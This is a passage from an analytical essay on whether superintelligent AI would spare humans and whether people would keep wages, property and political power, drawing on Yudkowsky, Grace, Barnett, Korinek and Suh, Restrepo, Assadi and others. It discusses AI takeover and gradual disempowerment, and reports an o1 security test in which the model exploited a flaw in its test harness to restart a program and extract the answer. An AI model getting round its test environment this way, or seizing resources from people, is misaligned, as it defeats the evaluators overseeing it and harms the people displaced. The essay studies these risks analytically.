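The tenants' position improved once they had some power. Parliament extended the vote to many of them in 1884, and in 1886, after rent strikes and land occupations, it gave small tenants in the Highlands security of tenure. So the Clearances are a poor guide to what happens to people who keep a vote or own their land, even if their work is worth little.

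### Would a billionaire give you $77?

Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible argue that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Schmidhuber offers a similar reassurance when he remarks that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) turns the comparison with the rich around and uses the same tiny fraction to argue the opposite.

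The fraction is easy to work out. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius r of about 6,400 kilometres at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres. Sunlight spreads out evenly over a sphere of that radius, so the share that hits the Earth is

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Suppose a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere. If it left a gap so that sunlight could reach the Earth, it would lose the share of the Sun's energy that passed through the gap. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's wealth, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

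Both sides accept that such an AI would give up very little by sparing people. Someone replying to *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't give the AI a reason to spare them. He writes that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and that the argument depends almost entirely on that condition.

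Yudkowsky acknowledges that his argument needs at least one AI that wants practically all the sunlight, and he gives several reasons to expect one. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. Some people stop working once they have a million dollars, but others, like Elon Musk, keep going. And a lazy AI might create a successor that wasn't lazy, because that could be the easiest way to get things done.

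Yudkowsky also cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, started a new copy of the program and made it output the answer. He takes this as a sign that training AIs to solve hard problems makes them tenacious.

These reasons make it plausible that developers will build some very ambitious AIs. They give less support to the claim that one such AI would get all the sunlight, since other AIs might want some of it or might stop that AI from taking it all. Tenacity also doesn't imply unlimited wants. The o1 model went to great lengths to get one answer, but nothing suggests that it would have kept seeking more answers indefinitely.

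Readers of the essay objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. Anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for less fortunate people would have been right. Yudkowsky replies that his argument is not about whether Arnault has ever done any good. Even if Arnault handed out $77 at random until his money was gone, he could do so only about 2.2 billion times, and there are far more possible things to spend $77 on, so you would probably get nothing.

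But there is only one Earth, and it already has people on it, so humanity is not one of billions of similar applicants. Another reader answered that people might still have to compete with earlier generations of AI, which could also ask for help and which a superintelligence might find more deserving. Whether it would give people high priority depends on what it cares about, and its wealth doesn't determine that.

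A more damaging objection is that declining to give is different from taking. The Earth already gets its sunlight, so an AI that blocked it would be taking something away. Many people who would never give a stranger $77 would also never steal $77 from one, even if they were sure of getting away with it. Arnault's refusal to give is therefore poor evidence of whether he would steal.

An AI that cared only about its income would see no difference between leaving a gap in its Dyson sphere and giving away something of equal value, because it would lose the same amount either way. The objection works only if the AI has some respect for what others already have. In humans, that respect comes from law, habit and sympathy, so the corrected comparison still depends on whether an AI would share those restraints. Even an AI that respected property might not think it was taking anything, because nobody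 owns sunlight before it reaches the Earth. Similarly, a farmer who diverts a stream on his own land may not feel that he has robbed the village downstream.

One reader asked instead whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. A superintelligence that destroyed its creators might look like a dangerous partner to other superintelligences, including any it later met in space. Another reader replied that those superintelligences might see humans as something like rocks, which nobody can make or break a bargain with. The reputation argument is more convincing if the AI had promised people something, because other AIs would then have seen it break its word.

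Yudkowsky later wrote that the essay refutes only the argument that superintelligences will leave humanity alone, even if they are not aligned, because the solar system is large. It does not try to show that AIs will not care about people. He adds that if an AI did care, the solar system would not need to be large for people to survive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

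The argument succeeds within those limits. The essay's title goes further, because "will not spare" is true only if superintelligences don't care about people and have nothing to gain from them. Arnault gains from his employees, and he pays them far more than $77. Yudkowsky answers that people would be like someone trying to sell Arnault a cookie he could buy for less elsewhere.

### Why people don't trade with ants

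Another common reply to the hope that AI would trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this reply is wrong about why they don't. Ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning pipes, mending small cracks, looking for leaks inside walls or chasing other insects off crops. People can't get these services by force, which only lets them kill the ants and take their dirt.

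Grace roughly estimates the value of ant labour. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs about $3 if they eat sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram animal, it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that this is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the colony could keep the floor clean for $5 a day. A human cleaner in the United States costs around $35 an hour.

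If people could offer ants honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain and people wouldn't need poison. On Grace's account, people don't make this deal because they can't explain it to the ants. Ants may also be unable to remember a promise they made five minutes ago. An AI could talk to people, and even a simple message can be very useful.

The kitchen deal is Grace's most useful example because even ants with no useful skills could make it, if they were in the way and able to move. Humans could probably always offer to move out of an AI's way, as long as they had somewhere to go and getting them to move was easier than killing them.

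Grace's cafeteria example is less reassuring because it compares ants with a human cleaner, and the cafeteria might have a better alternative. If a robot vacuum cleaner costs $300 and lasts three years, it costs less than 30 cents a day, and the ants are no longer worth $5. Grace accepts that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, whereas ants can do things that humans can't. She expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while even after AI becomes very powerful.

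Communication has not always led to trade, either. People can communicate with dogs and horses well enough to put them to work, but mostly own and breed these animals instead of paying them. Humans would be much better than dogs at negotiating, but that would help only if the AI had some reason to negotiate.

### Do the strong usually leave other species alone?

The wolves that spare young gelada monkeys are one example in a broader argument that powerful parties with conflicting aims usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference. Humans protect honeybees because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish and don't try to exterminate them. Hardly anyone thinks about plankton. More power would not necessarily change this, because technology that makes it easier to kill jellyfish may also make it easier to avoid them.

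This last point is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an AI would kill people just because it could. But power also affects how many resources the stronger party uses. A fishing village can ignore a forest that a city of a million people will cut down for timber and farmland. Counting the species that humans avoid or ignore today also leaves out the ones that did not survive.

The Xerces blue, for instance, was a butterfly that lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco. It didn't compete with people, and nobody wanted to harm it. The city spread over the dunes, and the butterfly died out in the early 1940s.

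Hawking's ants also lost their home to construction, but ants live almost everywhere, while the butterfly lived only in the dunes. Humans are spread widely over the Earth, but nearly all of them depend on that one planet. If an AI built over most of it, humans would be in a situation more like the butterfly's than the ants'.

A relationship can benefit both parties and still leave the weaker one with little control. A beekeeper, for example, decides where the hive stands and how much honey to take. People in the bees' position under an AI might be healthy and well fed, but they would be disempowered.

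### Can past cases give a probability?

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to use numbers instead of arguing over analogies. He collected reference classes, groups of past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI in some way, and measured how often they ended badly. For each class he estimated the chance of human extinction within fifty years, the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, or both. His weighted averages are below, with the range of his estimates in brackets.

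| What AI is compared with | Chance of extinction | Share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| A new and much more capable species | 6.7% (0 to 67%) | 6.0% (almost 0 to 50%) |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% (0.6 to 6.3%) | 13.7% (1.3 to 17.8%) |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% (almost 0 to 58.5%) | – |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% (0 to 0.1%) | 30.5% (34.3 to 69.3%) |
| Other alleged threats of extinction | 0.005% (0 to 0.06%) | – |
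| Governments and corporations | – | 20% (4.7 to 50%) |

For earlier inventions, the last column gives the chance that a major invention transforms society, which Freitas-Groff uses as a substitute for a share of resources. The figures for AI systems so far contain an error, because the average of 30.5 per cent is lower than the smallest estimate that went into it. He describes the work as rough and asks readers not to treat it as definitive.

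He combines the classes and estimates that the chance of extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with an average of about 0.03 to 4 per cent. He estimates AI's share of resources at 5 to 60 per cent, with an average of about 16 to 26 per cent. He concludes that AI is much more likely to control a large part of the world than to kill everyone.

The 4 per cent figure is the ordinary average of his estimates for the various classes. The 0.03 per cent figure is the geometric average of the same estimates, and it is more than a hundred times smaller because a geometric average gives much more influence to very small numbers.

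The figures for a new species vary just as widely. About half of all megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans reached the places where they lived. Freitas-Groff treats this 50 per cent as one estimate, but notes that other great apes are also intelligent and, as far as he knows, have not caused extinctions. Dividing the 50 per cent by the eight great ape species gives 6.25 per cent, and dividing it by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.11 per cent.

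The undivided figure seems to fit a superintelligence better. Gorillas are clever, but they never became capable enough, relative to their neighbours, to take over the continent. However, humans hunted large animals for food, and an AI would have no such use for people. Freitas-Groff replies that hunting is only one way for a species to expand without regard to its neighbours. But his data on birds suggest that it matters whether the newcomer is a predator. Each predatory mammal that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals had no measurable effect. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent of diet would be for an AI.

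Critics call this method "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some reference classes are more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. In his analysis, people should worry more about AI the more weight they give to what humans did to other animals.

A single case can refute a general claim. The strong do not always attack the weak, as the billionaire's cleaner shows, and harmless people are not always left in peace, since the tenants of Strathnaver were not. But we cannot tell from these cases how likely an AI is to behave like the billionaire or like Sellar. The stronger party in the human cases had human feelings and answered to other humans, while the weaker party in the animal cases could not sign a contract or explain what it had to offer. No past case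 combines a nonhuman stronger party with a weaker party that can bargain. People also have a chance to shape the AI's goals before it becomes stronger than they are, a chance that neither the tenants nor the mammoths had with the humans who displaced them.

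## Would human work still earn a living?

People would probably always have some work to sell to an AI, because even a much worse worker can save a better one a little time. But the time saved may be worth too little to pay for food. Its value depends on what an hour of AI time costs and whether AI needs the same land and energy as people.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour either writing code or looking after patients:

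| | Units of code in an hour | Units of care in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI is better at both coding and care. But an hour it spends on care provides 50 units of care and gives up 100 units of code, or 2 units of code per unit of care. The person gives up only half a unit of code per unit of care, and so has a comparative advantage in care, even though the AI provides it 25 times as fast.

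The person and the AI can both gain from trade. In an hour, the person can write 1 unit of code or provide 2 units of care. Providing the care saves the AI 2.4 minutes (2/50 of an hour), enough to write 4 units of code. Any price between 1 and 4 units of code for the hour's care leaves both better off.

The same reasoning limits wages in dollars. Nobody would pay the person more than the same care would cost from the AI, which is 2/50 of the cost of an hour of AI time. If AI time is scarce and costs $500 an hour, the wage can reach $20 an hour. If anyone can add more AI time at $0.10 an hour, the wage is at most $0.004 an hour, or about 3 cents for an eight-hour day.

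The person has the same comparative advantage at both prices. Trade leaves both sides better off than no trade, but it does not guarantee a wage anyone can live on. Retraining would not help much, because when AI time costs $0.10 an hour, even someone who looked after patients as fast as the AI would earn no more than $0.10 an hour.

The essay *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* likewise objects that the principle of comparative advantage doesn't predict wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. The principle also compares trade only with being left alone. Unlike a farmer who owns her land, a tenant in a city can't turn down a bad offer and eat what she grows.

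### Will AI time stay expensive?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), Noah Smith makes the best-known argument that AI time will be expensive. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs because there will never be enough computing power for AI to do everything.

In his example, an AI can use a certain amount of computing power to provide a medical appointment worth $1,000 or to do electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

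This works only if the clinic can't cheaply buy more computing power. If it could get the same amount again for $50, it would use an AI doctor as well. The human's appointment is worth a fifth as much as the AI's, so she could charge about $10.

Smith rejects this objection. He argues that more AI would make society richer, and a richer society would find more valuable things for AI to do, so using AI for something minor would always mean giving up something better. He is right that AI time would never be free, but his argument does not show that it would cost much more than $0.10 an hour.

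In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) explains why economists can reach opposite conclusions on this question. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the work people can.) Economists have good evidence that when the number of workers grows, people find new things for them to do, so labour keeps its value. They also have good evidence that when demand for a manufactured product grows, factories make more of it and it gets cheaper. If people suddenly wanted four times as many socks, socks would be expensive only until manufacturers had built more factories.

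AI labour is both labour and a manufactured product, since it consists of software, chips, electricity and remote-controlled robots. Smith reasons about it as labour, while people who expect it to cost almost nothing reason about it as a manufactured product. Byrnes argues that its price at any moment depends on whether people and AIs find new uses for it faster than factories can produce more of it. If both happen very fast, the economy grows by far more than 100 per cent a year, which contradicts the lesson of economic history that economies don't grow that fast. Byrnes thinks this lesson, rather than those about labour or manufactured products, is the one to give up. He also expects an AI takeover to make the question moot.

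He guesses that human-level AI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run, based on how much calculation a human brain does. He acknowledges that nobody can check this yet because such AI does not exist.

Steve Newman, in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, objects that Smith relies on a model whose simplifying assumptions do not hold in a world of very capable AI. One assumption in the textbook version is that each side has a fixed number of hours to sell. This is roughly true of two trading countries, but the owners of an AI can add hours by building data centres.

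Smith argues that adding chips is expensive because the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This shows that chips are hard to make, but not that computing power is getting more expensive. If chip performance doubles roughly every two years, as it has for decades, a new factory that makes as many chips as one built four years earlier provides four times the computing power for twice the money.

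### Competing for land and energy

Cheap AI labour would not necessarily make people poor, because it would also make many goods cheap. A reader of Byrnes's essay expected the price of human labour to plummet and the price of manufactured goods to fall even faster. Suppose food took only labour to produce, and an AI could produce 1,000 meals in an hour. In the example with code and care, a person could earn up to 2/50 of that, or 40 meals, for an hour's work, whether AI time cost $500 or $0.10 an hour.

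But food also takes land and energy. Suppose a field can feed ten people, and a data-centre company would pay $10,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. The ten people would each have to pay at least $1,000 a year to keep the field in crops. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year at $0.004 an hour earns $8, so the company would outbid them, much as the sheep farmers outbid the tenants of Strathnaver.

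Smith recognises this danger. He argues that comparative advantage protects human wages if the amount of AI is limited by something people don't need, such as chips. It may not protect them if the limit is energy, because it could then be profitable to let people starve and run more AI. He gives two precedents in which markets sent local resources to richer people far away. Agricultural companies use most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving households short, and historians think that growing crops for sale worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

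He expects governments to step in before AI starves anyone. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he called for laws to stop AI from taking too much land and energy, which he described as its real economic danger, rather than the loss of everyone's jobs. His optimism about wages therefore depends on chips staying scarce or on people keeping enough political power to limit data centres.

Matthew Barnett, who argued that AIs would do better by trading lawfully than by fighting, doubts that the trade would feed people. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, starts from a standard formula for a country's output:

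Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1.

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output. If AI can do everything a worker can, running more AIs is like adding workers.

Let a be 0.6, b 0.3 and c 0.1. If AI makes labour a thousand times as plentiful and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 6 per cent of their old level, because each worker has much less equipment and land. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall to about half their old level, and technology would have to become twice as good to restore them.

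So wages would crash in the near future only if AIs multiplied much faster than the things they work with. Barnett finds this plausible, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be far harder. But AIs could also help build railways and speed up research. He thinks wages could hold steady or rise for many years, even after AI has spread widely.

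He is more pessimistic about the long run because technology can't improve forever. Even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AIs to a fixed supply of land pushes wages down until they barely cover the cost of keeping a worker going.

Before the Industrial Revolution, the lower limit on wages was what a person needed to survive. If wages fell below it, people starved, workers became scarcer and wages recovered. If AIs can replace people, the lower limit becomes the cost of running an AI, which could be much less. Wages could then stay below what a person needs to survive, because there would be no shortage of workers to push them back up.

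Barnett guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The formula suggests that a shortage of land alone would not usually cause this within 20 years. With the shares above, even if labour and capital both grew a millionfold, wages would still be a quarter of their original level without any improvement in technology. A fall below subsistence that soon would more likely come from AI growing faster than factories and roads, or from land mattering more than a one-tenth share implies.

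He is writing about wages, not welfare, since people may have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) even expect full automation to make most people vastly better off while their wages collapse, partly because people also earn income from investments.

### Wages when AI can do everything

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a formal economic model of the approach to full automation. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the others, so better machines can make human work more valuable as long as some important tasks still need people.

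Automation also pushes people into the tasks that remain, which pushes their wages down. Whether wages rise or fall overall depends on how fast investment grows relative to automation. If investors build machines quickly enough, each worker has plenty of machinery to use and labour stays scarce. If automation gets ahead, firms can use either people or machines for the next task, and wages fall to what it costs to use a machine for the same work.

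Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the future:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Each year, 1 per cent of the tasks that still need people, but never all of them | They keep rising, as output grows by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
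| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Sudden burst | Many tasks at once, then few more | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall sharply but not to zero. With their figures, the wage drops from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a fall of almost two-thirds, and stays there while the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. A worker with no machines would also produce 0.5 units. Workers today earn more than that because production with machines still requires labour. Once it no longer does, they lose this advantage but can still sell what they make by hand.

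Smith takes some comfort from this result because it means people never become completely obsolete, but very few people alive today could support themselves without machines. Even this minimum depends on land and minerals not being scarce. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour is no longer scarce after about 25 years. With their assumptions about saving and how fast machines wear out, the wage eventually settles at 0.14 instead of 0.5.

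Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but not about labour's share of income. He assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power, that computing power grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from work that need not expand, such as arts and crafts or hospitality. AI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work. It may leave some of the other work to people, but only because they do it so cheaply that automating it would waste computing power.

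In Restrepo's model, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. The limit of 2/50 in the example of code and care is a simple case of this rule. As the economy adds computing power, wages stop growing with output and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second. All the brains on Earth therefore do at most about 10²⁸, while computers might eventually do 10⁵⁴.

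Even so, he proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy with no AI. If a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, their output would be worth as much as their old wages. If this were more than they earn in the AI economy, moving them would increase total output. But a competitive economy already uses its workers as productively as it can, so their present wages must be at least as high as their old ones.

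Restrepo's result is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two compare wages with different starting points. Korinek and Suh start with workers who already benefit from plenty of machinery, while Restrepo's proof starts with an economy that has no computing power. Both in effect conclude that full automation leaves workers as a group no worse off than if they worked without machines.

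Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if production also needs something else in limited supply, because the people in the AI-free zone would have to outbid the AI economy for it. He replies that AI could help increase the supply of land and energy, that combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that people own the land. Landowners would benefit, but a worker who rents could still be much poorer.

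A rise in total wages also doesn't protect every worker. As Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian explain in *Discussion* (2026), wages in Restrepo's model adjust smoothly if a shortage of computing power limits automation, but abruptly if AI developers are still working out how to automate the work. Someone whose skill is the last obstacle to automating an industry might earn a great deal until AI can do the same work.

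We can't tell from 2026 employment data which of these models is right. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers, although employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Forecasts for the next few years don't show a collapse either. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages for cognitive work are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster. But these findings and forecasts all concern economies that still need people for many tasks. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so healthy wages now wouldn't rule out a later collapse.

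### What happened to horses

Horses went through a similar reversal. The United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840, when railways were starting to spread. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but increased the demand for them on short ones, because goods still had to get to and from the station. By about 1915 there were some 26 million. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the short journeys and the ploughing, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

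In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that humans would lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as horses lost their place in farming when tractors arrived. Economists often reply that people have been wrongly predicting mass unemployment from machines for two centuries. But the number of horses in 1910 would have supported the same argument about horses, because seventy years of new machines had only made them more useful.

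Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but it did not save them. Smith argues that their owners had better uses for the resources horses needed. Of these, he thinks city land for stables and people's time to look after the horses mattered more than food. This supports his view that workers are in danger when they compete with machines for something scarce, even if there is still work they could do.

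However, horses lived only on what their owners spent on them, whereas people own houses, land and shares, which may become more valuable as wages fall. People can also vote to tax AI companies or to reserve land for farming. If these protections last, people could live well even if their work were worth very little. The horse comparison is therefore much better evidence about wages than about survival.

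People may also have an advantage as workers because some customers prefer humans. Computers have been unbeatable at chess for years, but chess fans still mostly watch people play. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to keep for humans, such as the work of priests and judges. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when machines can do everything.

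Restrepo doubts that people would always prefer a human if AI did the job much better. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available, never gets tired and knows you perfectly, and asks whether you would still insist on seeing a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. These are good reasons to expect fewer human therapists and doctors. They are less relevant to jobs that people value because a human does them, such as playing professional football, which few people would watch robots do even if the robots passed more accurately. But there may not be enough such jobs for everyone.

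Byrnes raised a further problem in the discussion under his essay. If people can sell their work only to other people, but buy food and other goods from AI companies, their money gradually runs out. Suppose the people in a town start with $1,000 and spend half their income on one another's haircuts, concerts and lessons, and the other half on goods from AI companies that buy nothing from them. They earn $500 from one another in the first round and $250 in the second. After ten rounds they have less than $1 left.

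The townspeople's money lasts only if some of it comes back to them, for example because they own shares in the AI companies or the government taxes those companies and pays everyone an income. The barber could then keep cutting hair for the rest of his life. But Byrnes points out that people with such an income would be fine even if no one wanted to employ them.

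## Would people keep their property and political power if their work were not needed?

People could live very well without wages if they kept their property and their votes. But property and voting rights protect people only while the powerful respect those rights, and they have often stopped doing so once the holders were neither useful nor dangerous to them. People could also lose most of their influence without anyone breaking a law.

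### A comfortable retirement

Although Matthew Barnett is pessimistic about wages in the long run, he expects humans to become economically obsolete peacefully, with enough time to secure a comfortable retirement. They would live on government benefits and income from property, as pensioners do today. But he expects artificial minds and people who have upgraded their own minds to end up with most of the wealth and political influence.

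People could get richer while losing control. Suppose, for illustration, that people own 99 per cent of all capital, AIs own the other 1 per cent, and capital earns 10 per cent a year. The AIs reinvest all their income, while people spend 40 per cent of theirs and reinvest the rest. After 200 years, people would be about 115,000 times as rich as before, but their share of all wealth would have fallen to about 6 per cent.

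A small share of a huge economy buys plenty of anything factories can make more of. It helps less with buying land, because AIs with 94 per cent of the wealth could outbid people for almost any field or flat that came up for sale.

Average wealth is also a poor guide to how people who own almost nothing would fare. The poorest half of the world's population has about 2 per cent of its wealth. Most of them would have to live on transfers. Many of their governments have no AI companies to tax, so people in those countries would depend on the generosity of foreign voters or firms for their income.

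### Who would be next?

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs which relied on the property system would spare human owners even if human labour were worthless. (Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.) This goes further than Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which depends on people having something to trade.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't expropriate Alaska. Property there is worth roughly $1 trillion, not counting what the federal government owns. The other states could change the constitution to make the seizure legal, and they would easily win a war. Some Americans would object out of concern for Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone else would fear being expropriated next. The seizure would yield about $3,000 for each American outside Alaska, which is too little to justify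 making every house and pension in the country less secure.

Assadi gives Russia between 1918 and 1921 as an example of what happens when property becomes insecure. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so these figures overstate the effect of expropriation alone.

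Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, objected that people who produced nothing would differ from AIs that did all the work far more than Alaskans differ from other Americans. The AIs could agree to exclude only those who produce nothing, a rule that would not threaten any working AI.

Assadi replied that working AIs would expect to become obsolete too. If the best models employed weaker ones, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher pay because they could no longer count on keeping what they earned.

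Whether this would deter the best models from seizing human property depends on how much the weaker models still produce. Suppose the property would bring in 5 units a year and the weaker models produce 40. If the seizure frightened them into working a quarter less, output would fall by 10 units, which is more than the property would bring in. The seizure would still be worthwhile if they worked only a tenth less, because output would fall by just 4 units.

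A division between AIs and humans would not frighten the weaker models, but Assadi doubts that AIs would settle on that division. He expects many kinds of AI to work with people in mixed organisations, and he points out that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war. He thinks denying AIs any rights would make a division between AIs and humans more likely, because it would give the AIs a shared grievance.

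Humans already draw a stable line between those whose property the law protects and those it excludes. The law protects a baby's savings but lets people eat pigs. When Filan raised the example of pigs, Assadi answered that they can't take part in a system of property or respect anyone else's, but neither can a baby. The law protects the baby because it is human, and hardly any adults worry that eating pork weakens their own claim to their homes. Even AIs that varied widely in ability could define their own protected group by something as simple as not having been born.

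An AI would also worry less about becoming obsolete if its owner could upgrade it. Assadi asks why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answers that engineers can design an AI to be easy to modify, but evolution didn't make the human brain easy to modify.

Even if taking people's property were a bad idea for AIs as a group, one of them might try it. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so. With 200 independent AIs, the chance that at least one tries is about 63 per cent, and after the first theft the others have less of a property system left to protect. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another.

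He estimates the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. His argument wouldn't apply to it because it would have nobody to reassure.

### Owners who could no longer defend their claims

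Assadi reads history as mildly encouraging. The British did not confiscate all property in India, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Amazon is far more sophisticated than someone selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not take his property. Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of in which taking everything served the conquerors' interests. British settlers there killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants in the early nineteenth century, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to a smaller island, where most of them died. Assadi stresses that, unlike Amazon and the ice-cream seller, the two sides in Tasmania had never shared a legal system.

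The Cherokees shared many institutions with the settlers. By the late 1820s they had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia's government ignored the ruling because settlers wanted the land and prospectors had found gold on it. In 1838 soldiers forced out some 16,000 Cherokees, and perhaps 4,000 died.

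Assadi considers this removal irrational as well as unjust, because other tribes learned not to trust American treaties, which made later wars longer and more expensive. He blames President Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out. He may be right that removal hurt the country, but the settlers who got the farms bore little of the harm. Similarly, an AI that seized a city would keep the whole city but bear only part of the harm from everyone's loss of confidence in property.

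The Indian princes are a better match for people who live on transfers. After independence in 1947, the Indian government promised them annual payments to persuade them to join the new state, and it wrote the promise into the constitution. Within a few years the princes had given up their armies and their power to govern. In 1971, only about two decades after the government stopped needing their cooperation, Parliament amended the constitution and ended the payments. Many princes stayed rich because they still had palaces and other private property.

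Owners can lose their position even if nobody breaks a promise to them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay by Beren Millidge, disputes the idea that humans would stay in control of an AI economy as investors. One precedent is the English landed aristocracy. In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned some four-fifths of the land in Britain and Ireland, and they dominated Parliament. Then cheap American grain reduced their income from rent, manufacturers and bankers grew richer than they were, and governments elected by a larger share of the population taxed their estates. Many aristocrats remained comfortable, but they no longer ran the country.

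### How people could lose control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear a process they call "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them. They argue that people exert this influence deliberately, through votes and purchases, and less visibly, because these systems stop working without their participation. Whoever runs the systems therefore has to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably willing to take part. AI that can replace the participants removes this second kind of influence, which also weakens the first.

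People earn wages, and their spending determines what firms make. A firm that replaces its staff with AI cuts costs, so its rivals have to follow. Eventually managers also hand AI the decisions about what to build, because otherwise their firms fall behind. As wages shrink, firms earn more by selling to other firms, governments and the owners of AI than to households, so a builder who used to put up flats for nurses puts up data centres instead.

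Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking part of the economy but may be richer than ever, like the investors in the 200-year example. People who are absolutely disempowered struggle to get what they need. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment if the new majority of buyers wants the same land or energy that people do.

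Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $600,000. At a 30 per cent tax rate, the government gets back $180,000. If AI cuts the extra earnings to $50,000, the government gets back only $15,000 and loses a financial reason to pay for the education, though parents may want it as much as before.

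Soldiers also limit what a government can do, because they can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet troops sent to Moscow to support a coup never stormed the parliament building, where crowds had gathered to defend Boris Yeltsin, and the coup collapsed within three days. A government with AI-controlled drones wouldn't have to rely on soldiers being willing to fire on their fellow citizens.

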